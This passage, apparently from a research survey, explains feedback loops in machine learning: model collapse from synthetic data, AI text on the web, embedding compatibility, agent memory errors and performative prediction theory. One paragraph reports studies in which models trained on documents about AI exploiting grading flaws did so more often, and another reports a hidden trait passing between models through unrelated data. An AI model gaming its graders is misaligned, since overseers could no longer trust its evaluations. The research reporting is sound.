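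In the third task, the language model GPT-2 completed sentences, and the researchers counted quotation marks as a simple sign of repetitive text. When the model used beam search, which looks for the most probable text, the average number per completion rose from 2.5 to 5.7. When it sampled at random from the more likely words, the average rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. Overfitting the beam-search model to make it behave more like a sampler lowered its final average to 0.8, but its text became less coherent and it copied more of its training data.

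These experiments assume that users publish everything the model produces. Real users discard some outputs and correct others. This could weaken the loop, or strengthen it if users prefer stereotyped results.

### Fairness over several generations

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, studied how longer chains of models affect minority groups. In one arrangement, each classifier learns from labels that its predecessor assigned. In another, each image generator learns from its predecessor's images. The researchers could also simulate people leaving, so that if a classifier often gave a group the unfavourable label, the next sample of real data contained correspondingly more cases with that label from that group.

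They found that chains of generators converge towards the majority, and that accuracy and fairness can deteriorate even if the original dataset is unbiased. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos, combining these loops reduced accuracy by 15% and erased the minority group. The classifier chains get all their labels from earlier models, so m is zero in Taori and Hashimoto's formula and nothing corrects the labels. The result is therefore better evidence about loops without new human labels than about loops in which people keep labelling.

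Wyllie and colleagues also tested a remedy, which reduced the harm: they selected each batch of training data so that it represented combinations of group and label. This requires knowing which group each example belongs to. In the simulations, another model supplied that information, but if such a model makes more mistakes on minority groups, those mistakes will affect which data is selected.

### Why rare cases disappear first

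Model collapse is the progressive loss of rare cases and accuracy in models trained on the output of earlier models. Shumailov and colleagues, whose work includes a 2024 article, named the problem and traced it to three kinds of error. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) lists them: a finite sample leaves out some cases, a model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and the training procedure may not find the best version of the model. Each generation adds its own errors to those it inherits.

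Sampling error alone explains why rare cases disappear first. Suppose each model generates 1,000 articles, the next model trains only on those, and every model reproduces the proportions of topics in its training data. A topic that makes up 1 in 100 articles has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of being absent from the next batch. For a topic that makes up 1 in 1,000, the chance is 37%. Once a topic is absent, the next model gives it a probability of zero, so it never comes back.

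*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) shows that in such a chain, a topic's expected share stays the same from one generation to the next, as in the urn model of policing, but its actual share drifts until only one topic is left. A topic's chance of being the one left equals its share at the start. If 60% of the first articles are about sport, there is a 60% chance that the last model writes only about sport.

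This drift is slow for common topics. With 1,000 articles per generation, the chance that two random articles cover different topics takes nearly 700 generations to halve. Yet Xie and Hu report that collapse typically appears within a few generations when there is too little fresh human data. The most likely reason it happens faster is that people usually set language models to favour probable words, which makes their text more readable. If this removes 10% of the variance in each generation, half is gone after seven. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (2024) proves that in this case, under its assumptions, a single output ends up dominating the data from almost every starting point.

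In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) had the small language model Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 questions, trained it on its own answers, and repeated this for five rounds. Its accuracy on a separate test barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%, but its uncertainty about each next word, measured as entropy, fell by 60%. Among the fifth of answers with the highest confidence, accuracy fell from 87% to 80%.

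Most of the sharpening came from training on each answer twice, which pulled the model towards the answers it happened to have given. The rest came from cutting off improbable words. Whenever one word had a probability of at least 95%, the system chose it. This applied to 73% of words at the start and 90% at the end, as sharpening put more words over the threshold, which sharpened the model further. When the researchers removed both practices, entropy stayed flat. They tried this combination only once, but the result is consistent with the mathematics, because training on exact samples from a model's own distribution doesn't push the model in any direction on average.

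### Replacing old data or adding to it

In the example with 1,000 articles, each generation discards the previous generation's data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that data on the web accumulate, and they studied what happens when new synthetic data are added to the old data instead of replacing them.

In their analysis of linear regression, replacing the data adds the same amount of error each generation, so after ten generations the error is ten times that of the first model. If the data accumulates instead, the tenth batch is only a tenth of the data and adds only a hundredth as much squared error as the first. The total after ten generations is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/100, or about 1.55 times the first model's error, and it never exceeds 1.65 times. A follow-up, *Accumulating Data Avoids Model Collapse*, describes evidence that earlier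 experiments had produced collapse by deleting past data in bulk.

As in the urn model, accumulation stops the drift but doesn't correct existing errors. A bias from the first dataset or an early model can therefore last indefinitely.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) defines it as an error significantly larger than the same amount of natural data would have given. In the regression example, ten batches of real data would have reduced the error to about 0.1. The accumulated model's error of 1.55 is only slightly higher than its starting error, but about 15 times what real data would have given. So accumulation can stop the error from growing without limit and still lose most of the benefit of a larger dataset. Much of the apparent contradiction between optimistic and pessimistic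 papers comes from their use of different baselines.

Wu and colleagues extend the theory to many models that learn from one another. A model trained entirely on synthetic data can stay accurate if its sources lead back, directly or through other models, to reliable data. But a single bad source can make a model less accurate even when its other sources are good. In one of their examples, a model that learns only from itself deteriorates, and so does a second model that learns from it, even though the second also has access to a stable source.

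Accumulation is less dependable when a program first selects the variables a model may use. Geneticists, for instance, may measure thousands of genes in a few dozen samples. They often rank the genes by how strongly each is related to the outcome, then fit a model to the top few. In *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, Zhang and Chen (2026) asked what happens when earlier models supply the outcomes used for the ranking.

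In the simplest version of the theory, with p unrelated variables and r examples per generation, the average signal shrinks by a factor of r/p each generation. With 1,000 variables and 100 examples, only 0.1% of the signal is left after three generations. Eventually the selection is no better than random. If three variables matter and the program keeps 50 of the 1,000, the chance that it keeps all three is then about 1 in 8,500. Fitting the final model more carefully can't fix this, because the discarded variables are no longer in the data.

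Zhang and Chen then tested the idea on a dataset with 71 observations of 4,088 genes. As the labels passed through more generations, the selected genes overlapped less with those chosen using real labels. Predictions got worse even when the researchers fitted the final model to real labels, so the gene selection was partly responsible. Keeping real labels for half of the observations helped. Accumulating data protected the selection best under two of the three ranking methods, but was less reliable under the third. More data can't help if correlations between variables cause the wrong ones to rank highest, since a larger sample only makes the estimate of that wrong ranking more precise.

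### Two proposed remedies

*The internet is full of AI slop* (Caswell, June 2026) reported that even tiny amounts of human data might keep AI from degrading itself. The story is based on research by Jangjoo and colleagues, who show that in some simple statistical models, one outside example per generation is enough to prevent collapse, no matter how many synthetic examples accompany it.

A model that avoids collapse in this sense can still be inaccurate. Suppose 60% of real articles are about sport. With one real article per generation, the formula from Jangjoo and colleagues implies that the model's share of sport articles never gets permanently stuck, but varies over almost the whole range, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With 100 real articles, it stays within about 3.5 points of the truth most of the time, whether there are ten thousand or a million other articles.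 This is encouraging, since it means the absolute amount of real data can matter more than its share. But with only one real article per generation, a topic that makes up 1 in 1,000 real articles would still be missing almost all the time. Jangjoo and colleagues also acknowledge that large neural networks work in a very different regime from the models they analysed.

The remedy that made the news in September 2026 comes from *ForTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025), which found that a language model assigns higher probabilities to words in text it wrote itself. Training therefore skips any word that the model already predicts with a probability above a threshold such as 90%, and concentrates on less predictable words. Models trained this way tolerated 2.3 times as much synthetic data before their performance collapsed.

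Their test is harsher than ordinary accumulation. Each stage adds new human text, but the latest model also rewrites all the older text, so the originals disappear. By the sixth stage, only about 15% of the data is human-written. Under those conditions the method delays collapse, but they don't claim that it prevents collapse.

Sumit and colleagues tested this method. It stopped the model from becoming overconfident but didn't make its confidence a better guide to which answers were right. Replacing half of the model's answers with correct reference answers, the standard defence, left the model underconfident. They could mostly correct such shifts afterwards by rescaling the model's confidence, even without knowing the right answers. That makes overconfidence one of the easier effects of self-training to undo, at least while the model hasn't lost knowledge.

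### How much of the web is machine-written

The best current estimate comes from *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Pew Research Center, August 2026). Bestvater, Smith and colleagues ran an AI-writing detector on 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots of the web. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship or editing. In samples from earlier in the year, the share was around 9% on .com addresses, 5% on .org and 1% on .edu and .gov.

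Among web pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, 35% showed signs of AI. Pew Research Center cautions that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and that those pages are not a random sample. The AI detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, and nearly all of those were presumably false alarms.

*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used the Internet Archive and reached the same figure of 35% for websites newly published by mid-2025. The agreement is more reassuring about the sampling than about the detection, because both teams used software from the same company, Pangram. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (Wang, 2026) cites up to 74% of newly indexed pages, but this is a projection and includes pages that AI only modified.

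Dolezal and colleagues also found that AI-written web pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were, and that months with more AI text had less varied content overall. A future model trained on recent pages would therefore get a narrower range of content. They found no significant drop in factual accuracy or in the variety of writing styles.

These measurements help to show that real training most closely resembles experiments in which data accumulates and the share of human text falls. It doesn't resemble complete replacement, because Common Crawl, the archive that Pew sampled, goes back to 2008, so developers can still train on text from before chatbots. New text also comes from a mixture of people and many different models, and people choose what to publish. However, developers seldom publish exactly what they train on, and they filter the web heavily, so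 10% of pages may correspond to much more or less than 10% of the training data.

It isn't clear how much it helps to train on text from several models instead of one. In Wang's experiments with GPT-2, doing so slightly reduced the damage when all the data were synthetic. When half the data were real, it gave no advantage, and the share of synthetic text mattered far more than the number of models that generated it.

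Self-training experiments such as that of Sumit and colleagues are closer to the deliberate fine-tuning of a model on its own answers, where developers control the loop and can check the answers first. Dolezal and colleagues expect these later stages of training to be unaffected by AI text on the web, because the stages mostly use newly generated data or data from interactive environments.

### Models that select training data

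A model can influence its successor without writing any of the training data. According to Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models, the company had Llama 2 judge the quality of web pages, then used those judgements to train a filter for Llama 3's data. Even if people wrote all the pages, the older model's judgements affect which ones the newer model is trained on. A lender's refusals limit its later data in a similar way, but developers can check their filter with fairly little compute by training a small model on the pages it rejected.

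Research on selecting synthetic data gives mixed results. Sumit and colleagues cite a proof that keeping only the outputs a model is confident about prevents collapse in one setting, and a study in which biased selection accelerated it. When they kept the more confident half of their own model's answers, the model became more overconfident, though they ran this test only once. They also cite work in which an outside verifier improves a model at first, but the gains level off or reverse unless the verifier is perfectly reliable.

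Developers might prefer to remove synthetic text before training. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) scores a collection of documents as a whole by its vocabulary, its rare phrases and how much several small language models disagree about how predictable the text is, then compares the result with text from before generative AI. In a small test, contaminated data did not make the trained model less accurate, so the researchers couldn't show that cleaning the data helps. Legal, clinical and programming texts are naturally repetitive, so a badly calibrated filter might also discard specialised human writing that a model has few other chances to learn from.

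Models may be affected by what their training text says about AI systems, as well as by who wrote it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained models on invented documents claiming that the company's Claude models tend to exploit flaws in how they are graded. The trained models exploited such flaws more often, even though the documents contained no demonstrations of this behaviour, and documents claiming the opposite reduced it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports similar results from training models from scratch with varying amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. Both studies added such documents deliberately, so they show that the effect is possible but do not measure how strongly ordinary news stories and fiction about AI affect a model.

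A model can even pass a trait to another model through text unrelated to that trait. Xie and Hu describe experiments in which researchers gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate unrelated data. Another model trained on those data also came to prefer owls, even after the researchers had filtered the data. A filter for unwanted content would not catch the preference, because the data don't mention owls. The preference didn't transfer when the two models came from different base models, which suggests that the risk is greatest when a company trains a new model on the output of a closely related one.

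## Stored embeddings, labels and memories that outlast the model

A model's outputs can keep affecting decisions after its owner switches it off, even if no later model trains on them. For example, a photo service might let users search their pictures by face. A model converts each face into an embedding, a list of numbers (or vector) that is similar for pictures of the same person. The service stores these vectors in a gallery. To identify a face in a new picture, it computes that face's vector and finds the nearest ones in the gallery.

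The service can't compare vectors from two different models, because each model learns a different arrangement of faces during training. Suppose vectors had only two numbers, and the old model put Ana's face near (1, 0) and Ben's near (0, 1). A new model might distinguish them better but put Ana near (0, 1) and Ben near (1, 0). If the service then used the new model's vector for a picture of Ana to search the old gallery, it would find Ben.

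In *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020) tested how well a new face-recognition model could search embeddings stored by an old one. They trained the old model on half of the people in a large collection of celebrity photos and the new one on all of them. With false alarms held at 1%, the old model identified 59% of the people it should have found in a gallery of its own embeddings. The new model identified 77% in its own gallery but 0% in the old model's.

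The obvious solution is backfilling, or recomputing every stored vector with the new model. People who upgrade photo software sometimes see this on a small scale, when search stops working until the program has re-indexed their collection. *FastFill* (Jaeckle, Faghri and colleagues, 2023) reports that backfilling can take months for large systems, and that its cost often stops companies from adopting a better model they already have.

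An archive like this is locked in only by switching cost. The old vectors don't produce new data that seem to confirm them, and the service's operators may know that the vectors are inferior. Backfilling removes the problem completely if the service still has the pictures. If it kept only the vectors, to save space or protect privacy, it can never convert them properly.

### Training a new model to fit the old archive

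Shen and colleagues proposed avoiding the backfill by making the new model imitate the old one's arrangement. Their method is called backward-compatible training. During ordinary training, a face-recognition model has two parts: one computes the vectors, and a classifier uses them to guess which person is in the picture. Training reduces a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the guesses are. Shen and colleagues add a second term, so that the total becomes

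L(new classifier, new vectors) + λ × L(old classifier, new vectors)

The old classifier stays frozen. It learned to classify vectors near (1, 0) as Ana, so the second term is large whenever the new model puts her somewhere else. λ sets how much this term counts relative to ordinary accuracy. A simpler approach penalised the distance between the new and old vectors for each image, but it identified only 0.5% of people in the old gallery. Shen and colleagues suspect that this penalty restricts the new model too tightly.

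| Model that reads the new picture | Model that made the gallery | People correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 59% |
| New, trained independently | Old | 0% |
| New, trained to be compatible | Old | 67% to 71% |
| New, trained to be compatible | The same new model | 74% |
| New, trained independently | The same new model | 77% |

The compatible model improved searches immediately, without backfilling. But even after a full backfill, it was about three points worse than a model trained without the compatibility constraint, as the last two rows show.

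Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022), in *BT²*, prove that keeping a new model compatible with an old one severely limits the new model in some cases. This could happen if the old model put huskies and wolves in the same place. A new model that can tell them apart would have to either separate them, and no longer match the old gallery, or keep them together. In a test on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos, the top search result was correct 67.9% of the time for an independent new model and 63.7% for a compatible one. When the compatible model searched the old gallery, its top result was correct slightly less often than the old model's had been (41.3% against 43.1%), although it did better when a correct result anywhere in the top five counted.

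Zhou and colleagues reduce the conflict by giving each new vector 32 extra numbers for information that doesn't fit the old arrangement. The service ignores these when it searches old vectors. The extra numbers raised the new model's score to 66.5% and its score on the old gallery to 47.8%. But the vectors grow with every update, and Zhou and colleagues expect a service will eventually have to backfill everything and start again.

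Compatible training can also pass an arrangement down through several generations. Shen and colleagues trained a second model to be compatible with a first, and a third to be compatible with only the second. When searching the first model's gallery, the third model identified 36% of people, compared with 23% for the first model. The second model identified 39%, slightly more than the third, although the third had twice as much training data.

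The old model influences what its successor learns, so the effect goes beyond switching cost. In one version of the method, the new model trains on the old model's output probabilities for pictures of people the old model had never seen, which creates a true feedback loop. The experiments show that this loop passes on an old arrangement, but they don't test whether errors grow from one generation to the next.

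Another drawback is that the stored vectors never improve, as Seo, Uzunbas and colleagues point out in *Metric Compatible Training for Online Backfilling in Large-Scale Retrieval* (2023). They propose searching the old and new galleries separately during a backfill and merging the results by distance, so users benefit gradually and the new model needs no compatibility constraint.

An experiment by Jaeckle and colleagues shows why old vectors can matter for fairness. They trained a face-recognition model on 500 men and 50 women, and it recognised men 90.6% of the time and women 68.7% of the time. A new model trained on equal numbers of each had a gap of about one point. Translating the old vectors into the new model's embedding space cut the gap from 22 points to 9. The researchers then recomputed the vectors, starting with those whose translations were least certain, many of which belonged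 to women. After they had recomputed a quarter of the stored vectors, the gap was as small as the new model's. An earlier method that recomputed vectors in random order had to recompute all of them to close the gap as far.

### Adapters and the cost of migration

A company can also train the new model freely and translate its queries into the old arrangement. In the example of Ana and Ben, the translation only has to swap the two numbers. *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) tests small programs, called adapters, that learn such translations. Both models encode the same 20,000 items, and the adapter learns to turn each new vector into something close to the old one. This takes a minute or two, however large the archive is.

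On archives of a million texts or images, the adapters recovered roughly 95% to 99% of the new model's recall, which measures how many of the right results appear in the top ten. Vejendla estimates that this takes less than a hundredth of the computation needed to re-encode everything. Surprisingly, new queries with no adapter still recovered 59% to 72% of that recall in the main text tests, whereas independently trained models scored almost nothing in the image experiments by Shen and Zhou and their colleagues.

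A more serious problem is that an adapter may do worse than the old model. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When the Bill Falls* that an adapter is worth using only if it beats the old model, since a company can always keep the old system. In a typical upgrade they tested, the old model found 83.4% of relevant passages and the new one found 88.1%. An adapter would therefore have to recover 94.7% of the new model's recall just to match the old model, and recovering 95% would barely improve on it. The best of the five types of adapter they tested recovered 64%.

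Across 15 pairs of models, adapters beat the old model only once, between two models of the same family, and by less than half a percentage point. Part of the disagreement with Vejendla comes from scoring, because Vejendla counted a result as right if the new model would have returned it, while Zhao and colleagues used separate judgements of relevance. But on one pair their adapter recovered 98% of the new model's performance, which is within Vejendla's range, and still did worse than the old model, which reached 99.9%.

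Zhao and colleagues prefer a method in which the old index nominates, say, 50 candidates for each query. The new model encodes any of these that it hasn't encoded yet and re-ranks them, while the rest of the archive waits. If N is the size of the archive and K the number of candidates, the expected share encoded after m queries is at most

1 − (1 − K/N)^m

For 6,980 queries on an archive of a million passages, this gives 29%. The measured share was lower, at 25% to 27%, because popular passages turn up in many searches. On an archive of 8.8 million, the same queries required less than 4%. In the typical upgrade above, search quality was within a quarter of a percentage point of the new model's. Encoding 50 passages during a search added a delay of 31 to 187 milliseconds.

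Zhao and colleagues mainly conclude that reusing an old index defers re-encoding but never avoids it. This follows from their definition of a finished migration, which requires the new model to have encoded every item. Vejendla also describes adapters as a way to defer the work. But a photo service could indefinitely keep the old embeddings for pictures that nobody searches for, a case that Zhao and colleagues set aside.

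The computation itself may cost less than people assume. For an archive of one billion items, Vejendla projects three to six weeks on a single A100, a graphics processor (GPU) common in data centres, plus two to three weeks on an ordinary processor to build the search index. The GPU work takes about 500 to 1,000 hours, which comes to $1,000 to $2,000 at an assumed $2 an hour, and 20 GPUs could finish it in one or two days. If each vector has 768 four-byte numbers, the new gallery takes up about 3 terabytes, and the service has to store the old one alongside it until the switch.

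Vejendla's paper also gives a much higher estimate of about 100 GPU-hours per million items. At that rate, a billion items would take 100,000 GPU-hours and cost $200,000. The timings from Zhao and colleagues support the lower figure for small text models, since 50 passages in 31 to 187 milliseconds is equivalent to 10 to 62 minutes per million. Images and larger models can cost far more. The months that Jaeckle and Seo and their colleagues mention probably also reflect bigger archives, limited spare capacity and the time needed to fetch all the original files.

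Staying with an old model isn't always lock-in. One upgrade that Zhao and colleagues tested, between two widely used text models, made search results very slightly worse.

### Labels and scores that other systems treat as facts

Some companies feed stored vectors into other trained models. Jaeckle and colleagues note that these models must also be retrained when the vectors change. Labels and scores spread even more easily, because any program can read them. A stored repayment score of 88% looks like any other entry in a customer database, and a program that reads it may be unable to determine which model produced it, or when.

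Suppose the lender that wrongly rated carpenters at 88% obtains repayment records from another lender and builds a better model, which correctly rates them at 94%. The old scores are still in the customer database, and a marketing program sends loan offers only to customers with a stored score above 91%. Carpenters get no offers, so few of them apply, and the new model receives hardly any data about them. This is a feedback loop, even though the model that produced the stored scores no longer runs. If the lender used those scores only to choose who gets a free calendar, they would still be wrong, but there would be no loop because they wouldn't affect the new model's data.

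The lender could recompute all the scores overnight, but it would be harder to find every program that relies on them and every rule that staff have tuned to them. Suppose the old model overestimated the risk of default, so the collections department learned to phone only customers whose risk was above 20%. A more accurate model gives the same customers a risk of 12%, and the department stops calling them. The lender might then rescale the new scores to resemble the old ones, which is a crude version of compatible training.

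The same question arises with labels. Träuble and colleagues (2021), cited by Jaeckle and colleagues, studied how to choose which items in a large collection to relabel when a better model arrives, and what to do when the old and new labels disagree. Both decisions are much easier if there is a record of which model produced each label. That record is also useful when a regulator orders a company to delete a model, or when engineers remove the influence of certain data from its weights, because neither step changes the labels and scores the model has already produced.

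### Memories that AI agents write for themselves

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to carry out tasks in several steps. Many agents save records of past tasks and look up similar ones when they start a new task. The agent's earlier output then becomes part of its later input, so a feedback loop can form even though the model's weights stay the same.

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares four rules for adding new records to the memories of three agents. One agent answered questions about health records, one planned a car's path and one identified attacks on a computer network. Each started with 100 or 180 examples in its memory.

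| Success rate of the agent | Add nothing | Add everything | Add what an AI judge approves | Add only correct results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | 17% | 13% | 31% | 39% |
| Driving | 41% | 32% | 37% | 51% |
| Network attacks | 60% | 60% | 61% | 63% |

Two of the agents did worse when they stored every new task than when they stored none. Xiong and colleagues found that when a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent tends to produce a similar output, even if the stored output was wrong. It then stores the new mistake, so it has two bad examples to draw on for the next similar task. The best rule compared each result with the correct answer, which an agent in real use often can't do. The AI judge worked less well, and the driving agent did worse with it than with no new memories.

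*MemDoctor* (2026) planted errors in an agent's memory to track them individually. The distorted records raised the rate of wrong answers by 43 percentage points, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the distorted record. At the end of the dialogue, 80% of the distortions were still in memory. Without feedback, the model detected no error in two thirds of these cases. With feedback, it mostly attributed the error to the step in which it wrote the answer, because the record appeared to support that answer. The effect was large, though the test covered only 20 scenes.

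A wrong record in an agent's memory becomes part of a feedback loop when the agent rewrites its memory from what it has read or done. Looking up the record and repeating it is not enough, because that can leave the record unchanged. *KEEPER* (2026) describes agents that repeatedly rewrite a summary of what they know, and uses the term "self-consistency bias" for false claims that survive the rewriting. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) found that repairing how errors pass through memory updates worked better than repairing only how they pass through later questions. Doing both almost eliminated the lasting effects.

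Deleting a false memory may not get rid of the error. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, study agents that save general rules as well as records of what they did. Suppose an agent that does household tasks in a simulated home concludes that mugs are always in cupboards. It stops looking anywhere else, so every mug it finds is in a cupboard and the rule seems to be confirmed, much like the lender's belief about carpenters. If someone deletes the rule, the agent can reread its records and write the same rule again, which Wang and colleagues call "error reproduction".

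They tested four kinds of memory on three sets of tasks with three language models. In seven of the nine combinations, agents that kept both rules and records did worse than agents that kept only records. Their own design keeps the records, writes new guidance for each task and then discards it. This design had the highest success rate of the four in eight of the nine combinations.

These results fit the theory but don't prove it. The agent can retrieve only a limited amount of rules and records combined, so stored rules could do harm by crowding out useful records. Wang and colleagues also found that later rules were associated with earlier ones, which they describe only as consistent with error reproduction. Their design doesn't fully break the loop, because the records still show actions that earlier guidance influenced.

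### What early training leaves in a network

Companies also update models by training them further instead of replacing them, and the effects of early training can then persist in the weights. In *Early Learning Shapes Later Directions of Representation Change in Continual Learning*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on one group of categories after another. After each stage, they ran the same set of pictures through the classifiers and measured how the pictures' vectors had changed.

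They summarised the vectors' main movements during the second stage with 8 to 24 directions, out of the 192 to 1,024 available. A direction here is a fixed combination of changes to the numbers in a vector. In later stages, the vectors moved more along these directions than along comparable random ones. To check that history was responsible, they made pairs of networks that differed only in their second stage, then gave both the same later training. On average, each network's vectors moved more along the directions from its own past. When the researchers restricted movement along the early directions, accuracy on new categories during training was 6 to 22 percentage points lower than when they restricted a similar amount of movement along random ones.

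This is path dependence inside a network, but the study doesn't show lock-in. The early directions accounted for only 3% to 12% of the movement in the last stage of the harder task. The networks also learned new categories faster when they could use those directions, so the imprint may be helpful. There was no feedback loop either, because the networks' predictions didn't affect which pictures they later received.

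The experiments used four pretrained image classifiers and two collections of small images. They don't show whether a deployed lending model or chatbot carries a similar imprint, or whether such an imprint would make its errors harder to correct. If a company trains a replacement from scratch, it discards any imprint in the old weights, but the stored vectors, scores and memories remain until someone replaces them too.

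## What decides whether a loop corrects itself or locks in

Similar feedback loops can end very differently. On the simulated platform described earlier, one loop removed an initial error and another created a lasting error from an unbiased start. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) began the general theory of such loops. The theory covers whether a model eventually stops changing when an organisation keeps retraining it on data the model has influenced, and whether the resulting model performs well.

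### Stable models and optimal models

The theory starts from the distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that people would produce if the organisation deployed a model with weights θ. Each model has its own data distribution, whereas ordinary machine learning theory uses one distribution for all models.

Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss, a measure of how badly model θ predicts a record z, such as the squared difference between prediction and outcome. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that it induces:

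PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over records z from D(θ)

The performatively optimal point is the model with the lowest performative risk, where each model is evaluated on the data it would itself induce. A performatively stable point is a model θₛ that has the lowest average loss when all models are evaluated on records from D(θₛ), so retraining returns it unchanged.

Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. The same equations could describe a website with cooking videos and chess videos. Suppose that, without a model, viewers finish 70% of the cooking videos and 30% of the chess videos. The site then promotes videos that its model predicts viewers will finish, which changes how many they finish. The actual rate rises by 2 points for every 10 points the prediction is above 50%, and falls by 2 points for every 10 points it is below.

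A model trained on the old data predicts that viewers will finish 70% of cooking videos, but after deployment they finish 74%. Retraining raises the prediction to 74%, and the actual rate becomes 74.8%. The process settles at a stable point of 75%, where the prediction matches the outcome.

The site would get a lower squared error by predicting 83%. Viewers would then finish only 77% of cooking videos, so the forecast would be too high. But the extra promotion would make outcomes more lopsided and so easier to predict, which would reduce the error by more than the overestimate adds. With matching changes for chess, the average squared error falls from 0.188 to 0.183. This model is optimal but not stable, because retraining would bring its prediction back towards 75%.

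Stability is also much easier to check than optimality. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, an organisation only has to retrain a model on the data that model produced and see whether it changes. To check optimality, the organisation would have to know what data every other possible model would have produced.

### When retraining converges

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives three conditions under which retraining always reaches a stable point.

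- The data respond gradually to the model. If two models differ by some amount, their datasets differ by at most ε times that amount. The distance between datasets is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance by which someone would have to shift the records to turn one dataset into the other.
- The loss is smooth, so a small change in a record or a weight changes the slope of the loss by at most β times as much.
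- The loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards from its lowest point at least as sharply as a bowl of curvature γ. In a steep bowl, a slight tilt barely moves a marble at the bottom. On a nearly flat plate, the same tilt sends it to the edge.

Under these conditions, each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is below 1, all starting models converge to the same stable point, so path dependence is impossible. With a ratio of 0.5, less than 1% of the initial distance remains after seven rounds.

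Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining may never settle if any one of the conditions doesn't hold. If the loss isn't bowl-shaped, for instance, the model can jump between two extremes forever, however weakly the data respond to it.

The conditions are also hard to meet in practice because many organisations act on a cutoff, which makes the response sudden instead of gradual. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below some level. A tiny change in the model can move a student across the cutoff and change that student's prospects a lot. A companion paper by the same researchers, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), calls the usual restrictions on a model's influence "patently false in practice".

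Several organisations can also destabilise a loop together when none would do so alone. Farina and Perdomo cite an earlier theorem that guarantees convergence if the square root of the sum of the organisations' squared εβ/γ ratios is below 1. Ten lenders with ratios of 0.4 would each meet this condition alone, but their combined figure is 1.26, so the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence for the group.

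A loop with a ratio above 1 may still behave well, but a general guarantee that it will is unlikely. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the ratio is just above 1, finding even an approximately stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies that no player in a game would change alone. Nobody knows a fast general method for that problem. The difficulty remains even when the loss is a simple squared error and the data shift in proportion to the model. The proof concerns the worst cases, so a particular lender's problem might still be easy.

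### What remembering earlier rounds can do

The navigation app from earlier can keep alternating because drivers all change route at the same threshold. Suppose they avoid the country road if the app forecasts more than a 50% chance of a jam there, and otherwise all take it and cause a jam. An app trained only on the previous evening then forecasts 0%, 100%, 0% and so on, and no forecast is stable.

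If the app trains on every evening so far, its forecasts run 0%, 100%, 50%, 67%, 50%, 60%, 50%, 57% and so on toward 50%. Farina and Perdomo use an abstract version of this example to introduce a much more general result. They choose at random among all the models deployed so far instead of looking for a single stable model. They call this mixture stable if no single replacement would have a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces.

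They prove that many common training methods lead to such a mixture, however people respond to the predictions. The method mainly needs to have "no regret", meaning that over many rounds its average loss approaches or beats that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. Retraining on the full history meets this requirement for strongly convex losses. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) also found that retraining converges in a broader class of problems when it uses data from earlier rounds, though they look for a single stable model rather than a mixture.

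These results explain why many real systems don't oscillate wildly, but their guarantees are weaker than they seem. In the navigation example, the country road still jams every other evening. The app's forecast of about 50% matches the long-run rate and fits its records at least as well as any other constant forecast, but it doesn't tell drivers which evenings the road will jam.

### The stable signal

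Hardt deals with strong responses by assuming that the model never determines the outcome completely. Some part of the outcome, the stable signal, does not depend on the deployed model. For a video, it might be the quality of the video itself. Suppose the average outcome for a given kind of item is

a × (stable signal) + b × (prediction)

Here a is the strength of the stable signal and b is the strength of the model's influence. The developers train the next model to minimise squared error plus a penalty, d times the square of the prediction, which pulls predictions towards zero. Engineers normally use such penalties (regularisation) to stop a model from memorising noise, but here the penalty weakens the feedback.

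If the average outcome is m, the prediction that minimises squared error plus the penalty is m/(1 + d). Writing f* for the stable signal and f for the current prediction, the update is therefore

f(next) = (a f* + b f)/(1 + d)

Each round multiplies the distance from the end point by b/(1 + d). If b is positive, the process converges when b is less than 1 + d, and the end point is a f*/(1 + d − b).

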